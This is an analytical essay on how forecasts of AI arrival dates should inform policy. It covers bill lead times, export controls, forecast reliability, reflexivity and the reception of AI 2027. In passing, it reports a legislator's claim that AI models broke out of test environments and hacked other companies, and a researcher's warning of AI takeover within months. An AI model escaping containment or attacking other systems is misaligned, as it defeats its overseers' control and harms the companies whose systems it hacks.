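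Under other forecasts, the 18 months matter much more or hardly at all. Lifland and colleagues think an AI that outdoes the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Even if the president signed the Act today, most of its measures wouldn't start until June 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%, and someone who shares that view should prefer to spend the time getting the rules right.

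A single law can also have several start dates. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately. This is sensible in case advanced AI arrives early, but officials need to know which model to halt, and the evaluators who could tell them may not have started work.

People often underestimate lead time by stopping the count too soon. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July 2026) describes a 180-day deadline for officials to write each of three sets of rules. One set covers the licensing of independent organisations that would check AI companies. After those 180 days, the organisations still have to apply for licences, hire people and carry out their first checks. A plan that ends with "law passes" or "rules published" makes this error, because it should continue to the first day on which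 a company has to do something differently.

Executive action is faster than legislation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that a new White House task force had begun work. By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the task force had given leading AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is 11 weeks after Stan's report. However, the next president can cancel such a requirement just as quickly, and Kokotajlo's January curve put 72% of the probability after the current presidential term. A government can reasonably use executive action to cover the next two years while it works on a law for later dates.

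### Preparing too early and too late

Governments often hear that they should plan for transformative AI to arrive early, because preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues compare the two cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and the country may fall behind better-organised rivals. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only paid early for testing facilities and technical staff, which it can use anyway.

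But premature rules do harm that is harder to see. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups, restrictions may block open-source work or defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research that was never begun. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument that one mistake would do more harm than the other can justify almost any precaution if people take it far enough.

A policy is worth having if the chance that AI arrives early is above Ines's switching point, p* = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the policy's net benefit if AI arrives early and H is its net harm if AI arrives late. Suppose a small team that tests AI models would do 20 times as much good in the early case as harm in the late one. It is worth having if early arrival has more than about a 5% chance. A strict licensing system that would do only twice as much good as harm needs a chance above 33%. Adopting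 either policy too late would be worse than adopting it too early, but an official who gives early arrival a 25% chance should support only the testing team.

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on certain timelines. In their examples, aggressive near-term safety requirements depend on AGI arriving early, while a wait-and-see approach to employment depends on it arriving late. They also suggest what kind of evidence should determine the timing of each policy.

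| Policy | What should set its timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing of AI models, international forums | Nothing, so start now | Useful on every timeline |
| Security and safety measures | Demonstrated capabilities, with plans that assume the earlier plausible dates | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Support for research, computing and training | Nothing, so continue steadily | Stopping and restarting is expensive |
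| Help for workers who lose their jobs | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can match the response to the damage |

The advice in the last row works only if the system is ready before it is needed. Better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job need years of legislative and administrative work. If a ministry takes three years to build such a system and begins when unemployment rises, it will pay the first benefits three years too late. It should build the system now and wait for the data only before switching it on.

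The third row is the least convincing, because support for innovation depends on timelines more than Sarma and colleagues suggest. A research programme that takes ten years to mature is much less valuable if AI can do the research in three, and a government that thinks advanced AI is dangerous may not want to speed it up. Sarma and colleagues are right, though, that changing course with every new forecast would be wasteful.

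A policy can depend heavily on AI timelines even when nobody mentions a forecast. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would stop states from regulating some aspects of AI for three years. If that period began in mid-2027, it would end in mid-2030. On the adviser's forecast, there is about a 43% chance that AI research will be fully automated by then. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 would see three years as a short pause in state lawmaking, while someone who expects it in 2029 would see the whole period in which a state law could have helped. Legislators can expose such assumptions by asking whether they would still support the policy if they expected AGI ten years earlier or later.

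### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Whether this policy helps or backfires can depend on when powerful AI arrives. At first the controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that the controls may well have backfired by 2035, because China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips.

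There is some evidence of both effects. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In 2023, less than a year after the controls began, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. But China had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, so it would have made some of this progress without the controls. This evidence doesn't show how large either effect is, or when the second will outweigh the first.

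An official therefore needs two forecasts, one for AI and one for Chinese chips, to estimate the chance that AI arrives before China catches up. Suppose an official in 2022 valued the controls at +4 if AI arrived first and −3 if China caught up first. The controls would have been worth adopting if the chance of AI arriving first was above 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%.

An official deciding in 2026 whether to keep the controls should use different numbers. China has already started to build its industry and would probably continue if the controls ended, so the loss from keeping them in the late case might now be only 1. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Someone who gives AI a 30% chance of arriving first should have opposed the controls in 2022 and should support keeping them now. These invented values illustrate the common mistake of judging whether to continue a policy by the arguments for and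 against starting it.

Ord says the White House considered the risk that the controls would backfire when it drafted them, but was focused on shorter timelines. That may have been reasonable given the forecast it used. Officials then need to regularly review how far behind Chinese chips are, because each year without transformative AI makes longer timelines more likely.

### Whether probabilities can justify a policy

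In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that a government has to justify its use of power and should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose estimate leads to a burdensome restriction must therefore be able to explain the estimate to the public.

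Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to estimate a risk, and think all of them fail for human extinction from AI. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but nobody has such a theory for AI.

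That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. An AI expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

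Track records can't show whose forecasts of AI risk are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does so except that they never go below 1%. With a widely used scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published risk estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

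Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. "Negligible" is a claim about probability, and readers will interpret it differently. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, also thinks changes in a forecast can be useful when its exact level is not. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while news outlets were still publishing contradictory predictions.

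In another of Hickman's examples, one person gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance and another gives it a 10% chance. Each can say in advance how much they would change their estimate if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance and would then raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Those numbers are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance can raise another probability at most a hundredfold, which here means to one in 10,000. The exercise is still useful because it turns an argument about worldviews into a question about something that could happen next year.

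Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to arrival dates. AGI has never arrived before, and forecasters may have chosen their profession because they expect AGI soon. The definitions are a problem too. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but measured parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak to matter for policy.

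The statistical objection mostly does not apply to timeline forecasts, because their probabilities are not tiny. If events of some kind happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who says 20% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 50% after 25 independent questions. Those questions would have to be about milestones nearer than AGI, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over to AGI. Still, the short-range record that Todd scored is evidence, and it shows that most forecasters expected too little progress, the opposite of the bias that Narayanan and Kapoor feared. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept using forecasts of AI milestones for policies with lower stakes.

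Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification still applies, and more burdensome policies need stronger justification. A forecast date can help justify hiring people to test AI models, but to stop companies from building them, the government would also have to show that the AI is likely to be dangerous and that the restriction would help. Opponents of restrictions have to meet the same standard. As one reader of the essay pointed out, if the risks are too uncertain to forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase them.

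### Forecasts that depend on the decision

Officials have historically made too little use of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues say this is partly because most forecasts do not estimate what difference officials' decisions would make. A minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether a new law would reduce that chance to 10% or leave it unchanged.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave an example of how a single probability can mislead. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for the Earth, and everyone is sure that governments will divert it. The probability of a disaster is then close to zero, but only because governments are expected to act. If officials took the low number as a reason to do nothing, the asteroid would hit.

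A conditional forecast gives two probabilities for an outcome, one if the government adopts a policy and one if it doesn't. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a company fully automates AI research before 2030, with and without the SAFE AI Act. They could also compare the Act taking effect after six months with it taking effect after 18 months. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar questions about investment and diplomacy.

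The difference between the two probabilities is not always caused by the policy, because governments tend to act when they are already worried.

| | Chance | Congress passes the law | Disaster with the law | Disaster without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious AI incident happens first | 40% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| No such incident | 60% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The law reduces the risk by a third in both rows. But when Congress passes it, there has usually been an incident, so a disaster follows 17% of the time, compared with 6% when Congress does not pass it. Both figures are correct, but reporting them would make a useful law look as if it more than doubled the risk. The right comparison keeps the chance of an incident the same whether or not the law passes, which gives a 9% risk if Congress always passes it and a 14% risk if it never does. Officials can get figures like these by asking about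 one situation at a time, for instance "If there has been a serious incident, what is the risk with the law and without it?"

Even a well-designed conditional forecast is only half testable, because the government either adopts the policy or doesn't, and nobody can score the forecast for the other case. Such a forecast also doesn't help an official who misunderstands the numbers. Lina Khan bewildered experts when, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called her outlook on AI optimistic because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%. Sarma and colleagues add that agencies rarely start planning with forecasts unless senior officials direct them to.

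### When a forecast changed the decision

Politicians now mention AI timeline forecasts in public, but that is weak evidence that the forecasts affected their decisions. Better evidence would be a decision that changed after a forecast changed, or a schedule that makes sense only if the forecast is right.

The most prominent example came on 20 May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026, according to the forum post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*. She concluded that the next EU budget "will need to respond fast". In the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, she complains that the EU allocates 90% of its current budget in advance. The Commission then proposed a €2 trillion budget for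 2028–2034, which she called more flexible in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*.

The forecast fits that decision but probably did not cause it. Von der Leyen's main complaint was that officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 for what she called a different world, and she gave AI as an example of how much had changed. The new budget also starts in 2028, which is late for a response to something expected in 2026.

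The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan has a similar mismatch. According to Negele and colleagues, it anticipates that the next generation of AI models could be a leap towards AGI, yet the large computing centres it plans would open in 2027–28. Five of these centres would have about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025.

Negele and colleagues responded to this gap in a December 2025 report for RAND Europe. They forecast AGI between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and on that basis asked the Commission's president to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months. They wanted a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing, who could offer experts perhaps several times the normal EU salary to compete with private companies.

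Negele and colleagues propose that the EU respond to forecasts of AGI by ordering a report modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They argue that a report is worth the time because Europe may get only a few chances to act, and hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changes. They also admit that the EU had fully carried out only 43 of the Draghi report's 383 recommendations a year later. If the Commission ordered an AGI report in January 2027 and acted on it at the same rate, about one recommendation in nine would be in place by mid-2028. That pace is acceptable if AGI arrives in 2035, but if it might arrive in 2028, the EU should start hiring people to test AI models before the report is finished.

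In the call for a report, researchers cited a forecast to a government, which is different from a government acting on one. In the United States, what AI had already done seems to have influenced legislators more than predictions did. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had led her to support the bill with Obernolte. In her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the bill by saying that AI models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer also mentioned warnings from experts, but neither legislator gave a date.

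This matches the advice that security policy should follow demonstrated capabilities, but it can delay new laws. If legislators begin drafting only after AI has shown a dangerous ability, a law that takes a year to pass and another 18 months to take effect would come into force two and a half years after the event that prompted it.

The chip controls are the decision most likely to have been shaped by a timeline. If Ord's account is right, the White House knew that the controls might help China in the long run and gave more weight to the near term. A different forecast could have led it to a different choice. But his account is second-hand, and he does not say what probabilities officials used.

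Officials could show whether a forecast affected their decision by recording, before they decide, what they would do if the expected date were ten years later. If they would pass the same law with the same start date, the forecast did not affect the decision, and they should defend the law on other grounds. If they would act differently, their successors will know to reconsider the policy when the forecast changes.

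## What happens when forecasts are published and acted on

People who build, fund and regulate AI read timeline forecasts, so publishing one can change when the milestone it predicts arrives. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and compare it with Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate. Gordon Moore said the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The American chip industry used it as the baseline for its planning, so each company knew how fast it had to improve to keep up.

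### How a forecast can change the date

A forecast that AI will reach a milestone soon can make it happen sooner. Investors who believe the forecast expect large returns and offer AI companies more money, which pays for computing power and staff. Rival companies and governments then fear falling behind, so they spend more or test less, and the leading company has to hurry to stay ahead.

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland said he assigns substantial probability to late dates partly because he expects computing power to grow more slowly in the 2030s. If it kept growing at the present rate, his dates would be significantly earlier. A forecast that persuaded investors to keep paying for that growth would therefore change one of its inputs.

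Rivals also hear about forecasts quickly. Lifland and his colleagues published their latest one on 10 November, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered it two days later in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The article was mostly careful and included the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. But its one-line summary said that the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved forward by five months. Lifland and his colleagues had written that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. Kokotajlo's date for the superhuman AI researcher had moved by at least a year.

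Forecasting an early date can also delay the milestone, if it persuades governments to restrict AI or companies to pause. Lifland and colleagues have called for a pause, and Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, did the same in November after warning that AI might take over within six to 12 months. If governments act on these calls, the milestone will come later than forecast, and the forecasters will look wrong as a result.

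A toy model shows the forecaster's difficulty. Suppose everyone expects the milestone in 12 years, and as long as they do, it will actually arrive in eight. If a forecaster persuades them all to expect it in x years, it arrives in t years:

t = 8 − b × (12 − x)

Here b is the number of years the milestone moves closer for each year that expectations move closer. If extra investment is the main effect and b is 0.25, publishing a forecast of eight years brings the milestone forward to seven years. The only forecast that comes true is 6.7 years, where x equals t. If precautions are the main effect and b is −0.5, publishing the eight-year forecast delays the milestone to ten years, and the only forecast that comes true is 9.3 years.

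Nobody knows the real value of b, or even whether it is positive. It is probably close to zero for a single forecast, because few people change their plans after reading one, but a belief shared by the whole industry could have a large effect. Lifland and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A pause would not prove their forecast wrong, but it would make the forecast impossible to score.

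### Whether earlier dates change public opinion

There is hardly any research on how timeline forecasts affect investors, companies or officials. The closest evidence is Menon and Zhang's experiment on the US public. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was given no date. Everyone then said how worried they were about losing their job and whether they supported policies such as retraining, a basic income and limits on automation.

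Support for the policies barely changed. According to UC Merced, only people given the date 2060 became significantly more worried about their jobs, perhaps because they found it more believable than the earlier dates. The earlier dates may also have matched what people already expected. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that the median US adult expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five, although the survey did not define either term.

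Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's effects on the economy. Respondents knew little about AI, but many were pessimistic about jobs and wanted the government to act. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which over 10,000 people saw different accounts of AI. Accounts of future catastrophes made them more concerned, but they worried more about present harms, such as bias and disinformation, than about future ones.

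Campaigners therefore have little evidence that citing an earlier date will win over the public. These results are much weaker evidence about investors and officials, who may follow forecasts closely and have money or authority to use.

### How *AI 2027* became a prediction for 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors began work on *AI 2027* in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By the time they published it, their medians ranged from 2028 (Kokotajlo's) to 2035. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be "annoying". He answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether they really expected things to move so fast, and suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one.

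The scenario itself gave a different impression. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their "best guess" in the main text and explained only in a footnote that their medians were later, so they were partly responsible for the newspapers' mistake. They wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming overconfident, but the story splits only after AI progress has already accelerated sharply in 2027, so the second ending did not show that they were unsure of the date.

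A detailed scenario is also hard to read as a forecast because choosing the most likely event at each step does not produce the most likely story. In his AXRP interview, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

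*AI 2027* attracted about as much attention as Lifland had expected at his 90th percentile. He told AXRP that the title made readers focus on the date more than the authors had anticipated. He still thinks the scenario moved many people's views in the right direction and gave newcomers to AI safety a clearer idea of the danger. But he was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the authors offered prizes for them.

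Some readers used the scenario to make career decisions. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, but that does not show that it changed any government decision.

AI Futures Project moved the explanation of its medians into the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025 and published a fuller correction in January 2026. The correction covers articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, the *Daily Mirror* and *Inc*. Some of the articles confused most likely years with other kinds of figure and implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Others credited Kokotajlo with dates on the group's forecasting website that came from Lifland's estimates. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new most likely years prominently. The website had named Lifland beside the dates,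 but it now shows Kokotajlo's figures first because he is better known.

The confusion continued after the correction. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. It had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his forecasts had since become earlier again. Even Sarma and colleagues describe a shift from about 2027 to about 2030, which compares his old most likely year with his new median.

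Four weeks after Voss's article, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their November forecast, which again gave 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher. They had been surprised themselves, because in August even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied.

### The costs of naming a year and of being vague

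In his essay for Forethought, Ord writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, and he worries that people who warn about AI will lose influence if the AI they warn about arrives much later. By Lifland and colleagues' own figures, there is a 35–65% chance that 2027 will end without AI that outperforms top experts.

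Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gave it 10%. If it does not arrive, the sceptic had given that outcome a 90% chance and the forecaster 50%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give the sceptic 64% of the weight and the forecaster 36%. Ignoring the forecaster from then on would be an overreaction. But an adviser who believed the chance was 50% and told a minister that AGI *would* arrive in 2027 cannot point to a stated probability in their defence, and the minister may ignore their next warning.

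Some people exaggerate deliberately because a firm date seems more likely to make others act. Advisers can check their own statements for this by asking whether they would bet at the odds their words imply, and by writing down what they will say if the predicted year passes uneventfully. If they would have to explain that they never meant the date, they should change the statement now.

A vague forecast protects the forecaster but gives other people little to plan around. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but calls for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. The post restates the prediction so that it can be judged true or false, and argues that it is unlikely to come true.

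*AI 2027* shows the benefit of making specific predictions. The scenario depicted China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, and by August Lifland and colleagues could see that this had not happened. They could also see that their biggest error concerned how much attention the public would pay to AI. They could use the scenario to update their dates too, and calculated that AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. A forecaster can get most of these benefits without putting a year in the title, by publishing probabilities for several dates and some predictions for the next 12 months.

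### Forecasters who gain if others believe them

The heads of AI companies can raise money and recruit more easily if people expect powerful AI soon. Investors who own AI shares gain if others want to buy them. But a company that fears regulation may prefer officials to think the danger is far off.

Safety organisations have an interest in short timelines too, because donors give more readily when a danger seems close. People who already expect AI soon are also more likely to join these organisations. Lifland recalls that in 2021 he discounted forecasts of AI arriving soon because he thought people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards them.

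Readers can allow for a forecaster's incentives by asking how likely the person would be to make the same prediction without believing it. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a company head really expects AGI within three years. You also think they would publicly predict it 90% of the time if they believed it, and 60% of the time if they didn't, to impress investors. Hearing the prediction should then raise your estimate only from 30% to 39%. If the person had nothing to gain and would make the prediction insincerely only 10% of the time, hearing it should raise your estimate to 79%. Even then, you have only learned about what the person believes, and they may be wrong.

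Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests, as when a company head tells investors that AGI will take longer than they hope. Investment is also evidence, and Sarma and colleagues treat it as a fairly robust sign of what the industry expects. But a company may build data centres because it expects to sell a lot of ordinary AI services, and many investors can make the same mistake.

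Company leaders' forecasts are worth considering because they were more accurate than most outsiders' in Todd's review of recent forecasts. However, developments that the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. If their longer forecasts were off by the same factor, "two years" would mean two to six years.

A forecast's wording also matters to people planning around it. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. A month later, he said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would "possibly" arrive by then and "almost certainly no later than 2030". A planner who quotes only the first statement leaves out up to three years of the range Amodei gave.

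Conflicts of interest can affect the evidence behind a forecast too. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath mathematics test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Before relying on a score, a reader should find out who paid for the test and who could see the questions.

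A common error is to look for conflicts of interest only among forecasters one disagrees with. For example, someone might dismiss Amodei because he sells AI, but accept an early date from a charity that is raising money to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can avoid this by writing down what each forecaster would gain before looking at their dates.

### Giving a forecast to someone who must decide

An adviser might tell a minister, "AGI is coming by 2030, so we need to act now." The minister does not learn what AGI means, how likely it is or what the ministry should do. This version, which uses the invented adviser's figures for the SAFE AI Act, is better:

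> "I see a 28% chance that a company will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and a 48% chance by the end of 2030. My 80% range runs from late 2027 to after 2050. I assume that no government slows development, and I rely heavily on one researcher. A recent expert panel expects AGI much later. A team to test AI models would take 18 months to build. There is a 20% chance that it will be too late if you approve it now, and a 33% chance if you wait a year."

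Several rules follow from this example and from the history of *AI 2027*:

- Describe an event that someone could check, and say what it would mean for the decision. The minister can use the difference between 20% and 33% without an opinion on when AGI will arrive.
- Give probabilities for the dates that matter to the decision, and a range. If you give only one year, say whether it is the median or the most likely year.
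- Put the uncertainty in the title and the first sentence, because many people will read nothing else.
- State what you assume governments and companies will do. Otherwise, the minister can't tell whether the forecast already allows for the policy under discussion.
- Say whose forecast it is and what they would gain if people believed it.
- Keep the prediction separate from the recommendation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now do this by publishing separate scenarios, with *AI 2027* for what they expected and *AI 2040* for what they want governments to do.
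- Say when you will update the forecast, and use the same milestone and the same kind of figure next time.

The adviser should then ask the minister to repeat the forecast in their own words. Ord imagines a policymaker who has understood Kokotajlo's January curve and replies that AI could arrive anytime from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside that range. If the minister instead names a single year, such as 2030, the adviser needs to explain the forecast again.
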